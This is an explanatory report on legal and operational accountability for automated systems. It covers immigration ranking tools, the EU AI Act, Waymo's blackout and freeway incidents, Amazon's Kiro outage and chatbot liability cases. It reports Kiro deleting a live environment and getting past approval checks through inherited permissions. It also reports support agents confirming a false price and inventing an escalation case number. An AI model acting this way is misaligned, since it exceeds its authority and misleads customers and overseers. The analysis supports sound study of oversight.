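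Privacy International filed its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* with the regulator in August 2025, under the old rules. It argues that some of the Home Office's human review is so weak that the decisions may be fully automated. It wants the regulator to order the Home Office to stop using both tools, or at least bring them within the law. Computer Weekly reported that the complaint could lead to a ban. Privacy International has not reported an outcome.

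UK law also has an immigration exemption, which lets the Home Office refuse people access to their data when disclosure would be likely to prejudice immigration control. The exemption does not remove the right to have inaccurate data corrected. This right matters when a tool applies fixed rules, because one wrong entry can put someone on the list. Privacy International points to thousands of cases where the Home Office recorded the wrong name, photograph or immigration status.

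The right is of little use if staff cannot correct the record. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) concerns Helios, a border watch-list system that the Home Office launched in October 2024. Under the previous system, a dedicated team corrected errors in real time. Under Helios, only the owner of the original data could correct a record, and the Home Office had set up no dedicated way to report mistakes to the owner. It also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to correct the right person's record. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the relevant records. Border officers wrongly detained people for extra checks because of inaccurate data. Helios is separate from IPIC, so the reprimand does not show whether errors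 in IPIC's data are easier to correct.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems by their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes sorting emergency calls and setting priorities for dispatch, triaging emergency patients, and deciding who is eligible for public benefits and services. The list would probably also cover systems that rank patients for hospital beds or homeless households for accommodation.

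Developers must design these systems so that a person can oversee them and reviewers stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. An organisation using one must assign oversight to people with the training, competence and authority to do it, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. It must also tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them.

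Under Article 86, a person can ask the organisation to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, this right also covers decisions that a person made on the basis of the system's output. Someone whose ambulance came late could ask about the ranking even if a dispatcher had approved it.

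These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, an emergency caller in an EU country has to rely on the GDPR and national law.

On the Home Office's description, IPIC would be outside the Act even if Britain had remained in the EU, because the Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. If the department replaced those rules with a language model that produced the same list, an EU version of the system could come under the Act's section on migration. A further exemption covers systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, unless they profile people. Whether it applied would then depend on the Home Office's statement that IPIC involves no profiling, which someone would have to test against the tool's use of nationality, convictions and known associates. The DWP's scanner uses AI, but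 the high-risk rules would probably not cover it either, because it sorts letters and does not assess eligibility.

### An order moved down the queue

A business customer has much weaker rights. In the invented shortage, the distributor's agent could send nothing to small firm C while filling two other customers' orders in full. The table compares the positions of the firm, a person in an IPIC-style queue, and a sole trader, who runs a business without forming a company.

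| Right | Person in an IPIC-style queue | Sole trader | Limited company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct inaccurate data | Yes | Yes, if it is about the trader | No |
| Contest an automated decision | If nobody meaningfully reviewed it and the effect is significant | The same, but a late order may not be significant enough | No |
| Learn the logic behind it | On the same conditions, subject in the UK to the immigration exemption | On the same conditions | No |
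| Explanation under the EU AI Act | Not if people wrote all the rules | No | No |

The company's column is empty because data protection law protects people, not companies. A florist who trades as an individual could ask to see the payment history that put her order last, but she could not if she traded through a limited company, even as its only employee. The AI Act does not help her in either case, since allocating a distributor's stock is not on its list of high-risk uses.

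Like the small firm, Hospital A could not demand an explanation under these laws, and neither could its patients. The patients might suffer if the gloves or syringes did not arrive, but the agent ranked the hospital's order and processed no data about them.

A 2019 EU regulation requires online marketplaces to tell sellers the main factors that determine their position in search results. It does not cover customers waiting for a delivery. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation.

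Firm C might have a claim if its contract promised a delivery date, but that would entitle it to a remedy for the delay, not necessarily to an explanation. The firm can ask the distributor why it received nothing, but the distributor can decline to answer or forward the explanation its agent wrote, which the firm would have no way to verify.

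## Acting during disruptions: Waymo's cars in a blackout and Amazon's outages

In a disruption, a decision may do its damage within minutes, and an explanation comes only afterward. The operator of an automated system therefore has to settle beforehand which actions need a person's approval. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars requested human confirmation so often that some blocked streets while they waited. The same month, Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly deleted and rebuilt part of a live service without the approvals such a change normally needs. Waymo's cars are not AI agents in the sense used here, because they act through steering and brakes rather than software tools, but they too must either act on their own or refer the decision to a person.

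### Dark traffic lights

On 20 December a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes the software requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. The assistant gives advice that the software can use or reject, but does not drive the car, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

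A car that has asked for confirmation waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, that waiting keeps a car from entering a junction when it should not, and that answers usually come quickly. Waymo had introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

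San Francisco gave the commission its own account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA also wrote on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. This timeline combines the two filings.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
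| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities are losing power |
| 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests begin to far exceed the usual number |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher trying to clear a street near a fire is still on hold with Waymo |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

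Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights in the first few hours. That may be true of the fleet as a whole, but the firefighters had already been forced to move one car by hand, and dispatchers started calling Waymo's emergency hotline at about 3 pm. They made 31 calls totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. The longest call lasted 53 minutes.

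Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of nearly two per car. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo notes that the count includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic as well as those stopped at dark traffic lights. At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo claimed that these figures were confidential, but it released them three weeks later. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

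The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was much higher, because its staff were too busy to write reports.

### How the queue formed

Remote assistance works well when requests arrive at scattered times, but a power cut makes many cars send them at once. Suppose the cars send 300 requests a minute and the assistants can answer 100. After ten minutes, 2,000 requests would be waiting, and a new one would take 20 minutes to reach the front.

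A fleet of 800 cars can't have 2,000 requests waiting, because a waiting car does not send another. The queue stops growing once only 267 cars are still moving, since a third of the fleet sends a third of the requests, or 100 a minute. The other 533 cars are stopped, and each waits about 5 minutes 20 seconds. The table shows how two remedies would change these invented figures.

| Change | Requests a minute with every car moving | Answers a minute | Cars waiting | Length of each wait |
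| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 300 | 100 | 533 | 5 min 20 s |
| Twice as many assistants | 300 | 200 | 267 | 1 min 20 s |
| Cars ask half as often | 150 | 100 | 267 | 2 min 40 s |
| Both | 150 | 200 | Few | Short |

Either remedy alone still leaves a third of the fleet standing in the road.

The calculation assumes that a car can move as soon as an assistant answers its request, which is too optimistic for a crowded street. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some stranded cars were blocking others. If assistants answer requests in order of arrival, they may clear a car that can't move because the one in front is still waiting, and their advice may be out of date by the time the road is free. Smith suspected, while admitting it was speculation, that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests had made the delays worse than a staff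 shortage alone would have. Waymo later told a city hearing that it had created a kind of triage for operational problems, which gives his suspicion some support.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets either. The city's reports peaked after 5:55 pm, probably because empty cars still had to pass unlit traffic lights on the way to a depot or parking space.

### Waiting in a traffic lane

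Waiting for approval is usually the cautious choice. If a purchasing agent waits an hour for a manager, the company loses little more than that hour, but a car that waits in a junction can hold up an ambulance. According to Smith, a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not arguably falls short of level 4, the industry's grade for cars that can reach a safe state without human help. Waymo therefore had to decide both when a car should ask for confirmation and what it should do until someone answered. Pulling over to the kerb would have caused less disruption on 20 December, but a car in the middle of a junction may be unable to do so without the confirmation it is waiting for.

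Remote assistants can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. All seven companies the office questioned say their software would ignore dangerous advice, and none would disclose how often their cars request help. Without that number, outsiders can't estimate how many cars would stop if the assistants were overwhelmed or the phone network failed.

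### What changed after the blackout

Waymo's staff can now mark a district as being without power, so that cars there send fewer requests, and an alert tells staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly rise. This looks like the right fix, because hundreds of cars had been sending separate requests about the same outage, and marking the district once can replace many of them. But it depends on someone acting on the alert quickly. On 20 December, nearly six hours passed between the first dark traffic lights and the suspension of service.

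The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, adopted new rules in April 2026, described in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Since July, staff who can see what a car is doing have had to answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds. Companies also have to report when a car is immobilised in a traffic lane, but only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. More than 96% of the long stops in December would not have required a report. Waymo reports such stops to the commission but treats the details as confidential, so San Francisco still doesn't know where they happened or how long they lasted.

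Authority over the cars is also split. San Diego's transit operator objected to Waymo's expansion there, citing the blackout and warning that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks. California Public Utilities Commission staff replied in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that the DMV was responsible for safe operation on the road, and that local control was a policy question for another proceeding. They asked Waymo for its procedures during disruptions and approved the expansion in August. Each regulator stayed within its remit, but the local agencies that must work around stalled cars have no formal say in where the cars operate.

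### Closed lanes and a police traffic break

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November 2026, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers slow or hold back the cars behind them. The DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and the company's corrections evidently did not work well enough.

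Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including those outside California, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). It also recalled 4,488 cars because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and as of 28 November it had no final fix, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026).

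Waymo's cars stopped unnecessarily during the blackout, but on the freeways they kept driving when they should have stopped. Waymo's permit gave its cars the authority to use the freeway, but road crews and police can withdraw that authority for a particular lane or time, and the software has to recognise when they do.

It is unclear whether any of the freeway cars requested help from a remote assistant first. If they did not, more assistants would not have helped, because a car sends a request only when its software detects uncertainty. If they did, either the assistant gave bad advice or the software rejected good advice. Each explanation requires a different fix, and a decision log that included the requests and answers would show which is right.

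Nothing suggests that the changes Waymo made after the blackout caused the freeway incidents. But Waymo said those changes would let its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". On any road, cars that send people fewer requests block traffic less often, but people also have fewer chances to catch a mistake.

Before April, the DMV's only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a company's permit. Under the new rules, it can respond in proportion by restricting a fleet by road type, area or hours, so Waymo's cars could keep running on city streets.

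### An agent with its engineer's permissions

Amazon sells Kiro, an AI coding agent, to other companies and encourages its own engineers to use it. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage in December at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let the agent fix a problem without supervision, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, meaning the programs and settings that the service ran on. That can be a sensible repair in a test environment that nobody depends on, but in a live one the service may be down until the rebuilding is finished.

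Two safeguards might have prevented this. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro by default "requests authorisation before taking any action", according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Significant changes also needed approval from more than one person. Kiro got past this second requirement because it inherited the permissions of the engineer using it, according to Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*. A configuration mistake had made those permissions broader than Amazon intended, so Kiro carried out the deletion without asking anyone else to sign off. It is less clear what happened to Kiro's own request for authorisation. The engineer may have approved it or switched such requests off.

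Inherited permissions are convenient because the agent can do whatever its engineer can do without a separate account. But companies often give engineers more access than they use and trust them to know what to leave alone, which an agent may not know. As in the PocketOS deletion, the software allowed an action that the task did not require. Inherited permissions can also make it unclear whether the engineer or the agent acted, because the log may show only that the engineer's account deleted the environment. A separate account for the agent would solve that problem, and Amazon could give it narrower permissions.

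Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the event had affected only one service, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Customers use the service to track their cloud spending. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not give its length, and it did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment.

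The newspaper's sources also described an earlier outage involving another Amazon coding tool. The Stack reported that a senior employee called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It had told the newspaper that the other incident did not involve a customer-facing AWS service, so the disagreement may be partly about what counts as an AWS outage.

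### Advice from an outdated page

Amazon's online shop had four serious outages in one week in March 2026. The worst lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out, opening their accounts or seeing prices, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). An internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting, according to the *Financial Times*, which saw both versions.

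Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki page. Amazon does not say whether this was the six-hour outage. A social media post quoted in Legal Insurrection's *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents* blames the six-hour outage on Kiro's deletion of an environment, but the deletion happened in December and affected a different part of the company.

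Unlike the December deletion, this change depended on a person acting on the tool's advice. The engineer could have refused the advice, but may not have had the information to see that it was wrong. Someone who opens an old wiki page may notice its date or recognise a system the company has since replaced. A fluent answer based on that page might include neither clue. Automation bias may also have contributed, though Amazon has not described how carefully the engineer checked the advice. If the tool had shown the source page and its last edit date beside the advice, the engineer would have had a better chance of catching the mistake.

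### User error and AI error

The December outage would not have happened without both a bad choice by the agent and a mistake in its access permissions, but Amazon treats "AI error" and "user error" as competing explanations.

| | Access as Amazon intended | Access too broad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kiro makes a small repair | No outage | No outage |
| Kiro tries to delete the live environment | Other people have to approve, and probably refuse | Outage |

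Correcting either one would probably have prevented the outage.

Amazon also argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. Gizmodo agrees that a person could have made the same error, but replies that in this case an AI agent did. Amazon's argument is a good reason to correct the access controls for both people and AI agents. Whether the agent made an outage more likely depends on how often an engineer with the same access would have chosen to delete a live environment. If engineers did so in one repair out of 10,000 and the agent in one out of 500, the same configuration mistake would be 20 times as likely to lead to a deletion with the agent.

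Those rates are invented. The Decoder reported that Amazon told the *Financial Times* it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Amazon could test this by giving Kiro the same fault a few hundred times in a copy of the system and counting the deletions, much as Andon Labs replayed its dismissal with other models.

Amazon's statement about the March incident is harder to defend. The company calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and then explains that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice from an AI tool. That advice was one cause of the incident, though Amazon seems to mean that the real fault was in its systems, which let one engineer's mistake affect far more than it should have. Those systems were probably the most important thing to repair, since engineers will make mistakes whether or not they use AI.

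The label affects who is held accountable. Calling the December outage "user error" implies that the engineer should answer for it, but the engineer may not have set the permissions. Someone at Amazon decided to let Kiro inherit its operator's access, and managers had set a goal for 80% of developers to use AI coding tools every week. Calling it "AI error" identifies no one who should answer. It would be more useful to ask who could have prevented the outage and who has the authority to make the necessary change now. For the December outage, that is probably whoever controls access to live systems, and for the March incident, whoever maintains the wiki and decides which pages the tool can read.

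### What approval costs

After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to its live systems. In March, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shop's infrastructure, told staff the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in its most critical parts. He acknowledged that best practices and safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Both accounts could be accurate if the extra checks depend on which system a change affects, regardless of whether AI was used.

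There seems to be no public figure for how much these checks slow Amazon's engineers. Changes may spend longer waiting for review than being reviewed. If a team's reviewers can check 50 changes a day and coding agents raise its engineers' output from 40 to 60, the backlog grows by ten changes a day. After 20 working days, 200 changes are waiting, which is four days' work for the reviewers. Waymo's queue was limited because waiting cars sent no more requests, but engineers can start on the next change while the last one waits, so their queue may keep growing.

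A growing queue can also lead to approval fatigue, which Arslan's simulated auditors could not suffer. Amazon could watch for it by recording how long each review takes.

It could also keep the queue short by requiring approval only above a certain level of risk, or by removing an agent's most dangerous permissions. If Kiro had been unable to delete a live environment, no reviewer would have needed to stop it. Engineers would have had to do legitimate rebuilds by hand, which is slower, but few live services need them often.

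## Who is bound and who pays when an agent makes a promise or places an order

When Kiro deleted part of a live service, Amazon could settle most of the argument about the cause internally. But when an agent makes a promise to a customer or places an order with a supplier, the customer or supplier may act on it and later go to court. Courts in Canada and Germany have held companies responsible for what their chatbots told people, and commercial law generally treats an automated order as the order of the firm that uses the system. The firm can try to recover its loss from the system's vendor, but standard contracts let it recover very little.

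### Air Canada's bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, while booking a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to a page stating that the airline accepted no claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the refund six days later. Air Canada refused to pay, although one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

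The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its information was false or misleading, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result. Rivers found for Moffatt on every point.

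Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. This was his interpretation of an argument that the airline barely made, though later accounts often attribute the idea to Air Canada. Rivers answered that the chatbot was part of the website and that a company is responsible for everything on its website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

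The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The calculation contains two C$10 errors; the fares and taxes listed in the decision give damages of C$670.88.) Air Canada provided no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers accepted the C$380 per flight that Moffatt remembered from a phone call. The airline also relied on its contract terms without submitting a copy of them, and lost that argument.

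Moffatt did not have to show how the chatbot had produced its answer, so a misled customer is in a simpler position than someone a public body has ranked, who may need an explanation before they can contest the ranking.

### How far the ruling reaches

Other courts do not have to follow a small claims decision. In a message to colleagues about *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Hedley, 2024), the legal scholar Steve Hedley called the ruling low-level and its analysis rather superficial, though he expected many similar cases. The law firm McMillan noted in *A Word of Caution* that the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI. The answer probably would not have changed the result, since Rivers applied the same standard to the chatbot as to an ordinary web page.

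The legal basis of the claim limits the ruling more. The tribunal compensated Moffatt for relying on false information and did not enforce the chatbot's statement as a promise. A passenger who asked the same question after buying a ticket would have had no such claim, because the answer could not have influenced the purchase. In principle, Air Canada could also have won by proving it had taken reasonable care, but Rivers did not explain how much testing would have been enough.

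German courts have since reached similar conclusions. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a cosmetic surgery business whose chatbot had given its two managing doctors specialist titles they did not hold (Eckert, *Liability for AI*, 2026). The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and prohibited the false claims, but allowed an appeal. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the Canadian and German rulings may show that courts are in effect making companies strictly liable for their chatbots' statements, meaning liable even without proof of carelessness. As of June, the firm knew of no similar American ruling.

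*If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that in June another German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the information themselves. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority takes the view in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that businesses are responsible for how they deal with consumers, whether through people or AI.

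A California law, AB 316, goes further than these rulings by barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in civil cases that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault. An airline in California could therefore argue that a customer was partly at fault for ignoring a clear warning, but not that the chatbot acted on its own.

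### Wrong prices and invented escalations

In July 2026 the Australian toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap emailed a subscriber that the price would change from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. The 24 was a typo for 48, so the price was rising by about 5%, but the email implied that the price per roll would more than double. When the subscriber questioned it, an AI agent confirmed the wrong figure instead of correcting it or escalating the question to a person. The company shut the agent down and sent a correction (Mitchell, 2026, *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*).

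Who Gives A Crap says it found the root cause but has not described it. The agent may have had only the faulty email to check. The University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026) explains that a language model does not have a company's current prices unless the company connects it to a live database. CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent* suggests that when a customer disputes a price, the agent should look up the price again in the source system, and pass the conversation to a person if it can't.

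An agent can also falsely claim to have escalated a problem. In April 2026, Facebook's support agent told a user that it had referred his request to a person and gave him a case number. When he challenged it, the agent admitted that it had made the number up. A company that wants to know how often its agents escalate problems should therefore count the cases that reach its staff rather than rely on what the agents report.

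The mistake at BMW Toronto involved more money. A chatbot called Quinn offered Zach Giacomelli C$27,162.79 for his used car, exactly what he still owed on it. The sales manager said an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the debt as the price. A salesperson withdrew the offer and said the dealership would pay at most C$20,000. The dealership reinstated the original offer after CBC News called (Edelstein, 2026, *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*).

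The dealership gave in, so no court decided whether it had to pay. Giacomelli had responded with a slightly higher counteroffer, which normally ends the original offer. But a lawyer told CBC that Giacomelli could reasonably have believed he had a deal, since the chatbot had arranged a meeting that afternoon to "lock it in". The dealership now leaves such offers to people, according to Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026).

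A customer in this position might rely on apparent authority. Under this doctrine, a company that gives outsiders good reason to think a representative can make deals has to honour them, even if it privately told the representative not to make them. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the doctrine to chatbots and cites an anonymous Reddit post about a British shop whose chatbot reportedly offered a customer 80% off. The customer then placed an order worth more than £8,000. The shop's best reply would be that nobody could have thought such a discount was genuine. Courts generally won't enforce a price against a seller if the buyer knew it was a mistake, so a shop may find it harder to escape a mistaken 10% discount than an 80% one.

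### Orders that nobody reviewed

By contrast, a Chinese court ruled against a user who sued over a chatbot's promise. The chatbot had given the user, named Liang, incorrect information and offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. According to City News Service, the court reasoned that AI has no legal capacity and so cannot express an intention to be bound.

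The outcome is easier to accept than the reasoning. The developer was not selling anything the promise concerned, whereas Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares on its own website. But if the intention to be bound has to come from the machine, no company could safely accept an order from another company's purchasing software. Commercial law in many places avoids this problem by treating the firm's decision to use the software as the source of that intention.

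In the United States, the main rule is in the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that initiates actions or responds to messages without a person's review. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew about the deal. In their comments, the drafters describe the program as a tool. In their example, a firm's computer orders goods when it receives certain stock data, and the order counts as the firm's act.

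In the imagined price spike described earlier, a system bought within its programmed tolerance, but the procurement team denied that it was authorised to pay so much. Under the American rule, the supplier would probably win, because the team's objection concerns authority inside the firm and the firm's own tool sent the order. If a human buyer had placed the order, the firm could at least have argued that the supplier should have doubted the buyer's authority, but it is harder to argue that a tool exceeded its authority.

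The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws based the Act on programs that follow preset instructions, but it foresaw that software might one day learn and act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a United Nations text that countries can adopt, addresses this more directly. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing automated actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome alone does not prevent attribution.

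An order can be attributed to a company and still be disputed as a mistake. Suppose a buyer sends an order for 100 widgets and its software changes the number to 1,000 on the way. Under the American Act, the buyer can cancel if both companies had agreed to use a check that would have caught the change and only the buyer used it. If the agent itself chose the wrong number, the outcome depends on any agreed check, the contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

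### Ether at 250 times the market price

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, is the leading case on mistakes by trading software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. That program normally placed most of the orders that kept the market supplied, so few offers remained. Quoine's software then calculated that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, and bought ether for them at the best price available.

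That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, so that the firm's software would keep working if the market was nearly empty. The usual price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, the two customers bought about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price, that ether would have cost about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

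Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because its customers had made a mistake and B2C2 had exploited it. A majority of the court disagreed. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but this was not a mistake about a term of the contracts. Even if it had been, Quoine would have needed to show that B2C2 knew or should have known about it.

Since software has no knowledge in the legal sense, the court asked whether its programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known when he set the price that only someone acting under a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. It also considered anything that he or the people running the program learned before the trades. The evidence suggested that he had mainly wanted to protect B2C2 from unexpected events. On the morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine about a "major" database breakdown,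 which he would not have done if he had set the price to exploit such a mistake.

Quoine asked the court to consider whether the traders would have agreed to such a price if they had met face to face. The majority thought this artificial because the parties had chosen to trade without a final review. Quoine therefore lost on breach of contract, but it won its appeal on a separate breach of trust claim.

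The court limited its approach to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. Language models often do not, as the repeated Beer Games showed, and no programmer chooses the price at which an agent will buy. Suppose a supplier lists a £400 pump at £40 by mistake and a manufacturer's agent orders 500 of them. Nobody at the manufacturer intended to exploit typos, so under the Singapore test the manufacturer might keep the £180,000 saving. But the agent's written reasoning might have included that the price was probably wrong and that it should buy before the supplier noticed. If no employee had read this, it is unclear whether a court would treat it as the manufacturer's knowledge. The supplier would have a much stronger case if a manager had read it and let the agent keep buying.

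There seems to be no published ruling yet on a mistaken order that a language model placed with another business. Companies can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in advance on what happens when an automated order looks wrong. Two law professors have drafted standard clauses for such agreements in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), but the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

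### A £2 million order and a £150,000 fee

A company that has to pay for its agent's mistake will probably try to recover the money from the vendor. The law firm Foley & Lardner warns manufacturers that standard AI contracts usually cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid, often a single year's subscription. Many also exclude consequential loss, which is further loss that follows from a failure, such as lost production. The law firm thinks this exclusion may also cover surplus stock and emergency freight, two of the most likely results of an agent's error.

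In an invented example, a manufacturer needs 10,000 motors at £200 each. One night, its data feed sends every customer order twice, so its agent calculates that demand has doubled and orders 20,000 motors. The extra 10,000 cost £2 million. A doubled order is not obviously a mistake, so the supplier can probably insist on payment. The surplus is worthless because the motors fit only a product the manufacturer is about to discontinue. The manufacturer pays its AI vendor £150,000 a year.

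| Situation | Vendor pays | Manufacturer bears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor at fault, no cap | £2,000,000 | £0 |
| Vendor at fault, cap of five years' fees | £750,000 | £1,250,000 |
| Vendor at fault, cap of one year's fees | £150,000 | £1,850,000 |
| Vendor at fault, but the contract excludes this kind of loss | £0 | £2,000,000 |
| Vendor not at fault | £0 | £2,000,000 |

With the usual cap, the manufacturer bears at least £1.85 million, before storage and legal costs. If it could sell the surplus for £1.2 million, its loss would fall to £800,000, but the vendor would still pay no more than £150,000. A technical limit on the size of orders could have prevented the loss.

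The company that built the underlying language model is likely to be even harder to hold liable. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the line, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*. Its statement is not law, but English judges have adopted some of the group's earlier ones.

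### Proving what failed

To recover even £150,000, the manufacturer has to show that the vendor was responsible. Foley & Lardner say the fault could lie in the model, the data, the configuration or the supervision. A fault in each would leave different evidence in a decision log.

| What failed | What the log would show | Who would probably answer for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The agent received each order once but counted it twice | AI vendor |
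| Data | The agent received each order twice | Whoever supplied or maintained the feed |
| Configuration | Someone had switched off the check for duplicates | The manufacturer's IT team or the firm that installed the system |
| Supervision | The system sent a warning and nobody acted on it | Manufacturer |

Suppose the manufacturer kept only the purchase order and the agent's stated reason, that demand had doubled. That reason fits all four explanations. By the time lawyers get involved, someone may have repaired the feed and the vendor may have updated the model, in which case nobody can rerun the decision under the original conditions. In a civil case, the claimant usually has to prove that its explanation is more likely than not. Although something clearly went wrong, the manufacturer can't prove its case against the vendor if all four explanations look equally likely.

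Several faults may also have combined. The feed may have duplicated the orders, and the vendor may have promised a check that failed to detect the duplicates. With a full log, a court could divide responsibility among those at fault.

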